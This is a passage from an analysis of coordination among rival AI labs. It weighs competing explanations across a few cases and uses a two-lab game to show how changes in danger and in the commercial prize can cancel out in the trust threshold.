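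With six explanations and only five cases, many weightings of the explanations would fit the table. In all three cases outside AI, rivals reached an agreement, so learning which obstacles matter most would require comparing them with similar industries where rivals tried and failed to agree. Failed attempts are harder to find because they leave no institute or consortium behind.

Several conditions also changed together between 2018 and 2026. The danger became more visible, outsiders learned more about testing models, the White House took an interest, and the commercial stakes became far larger. OpenAI was a non-profit funded by donations in 2018, and Anthropic was a listed company by the end of 2026.

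Such changes can cancel out. Suppose that greater danger lowers P from 4 to 2 in the two-lab game, while a bigger prize raises T from 8 to 9. The trust threshold is then 2 / (1 + 2) = 0.67, the same as before. Someone who saw no speed limit in either year might conclude that neither the danger nor the prize mattered, even though each had a large effect on the threshold.
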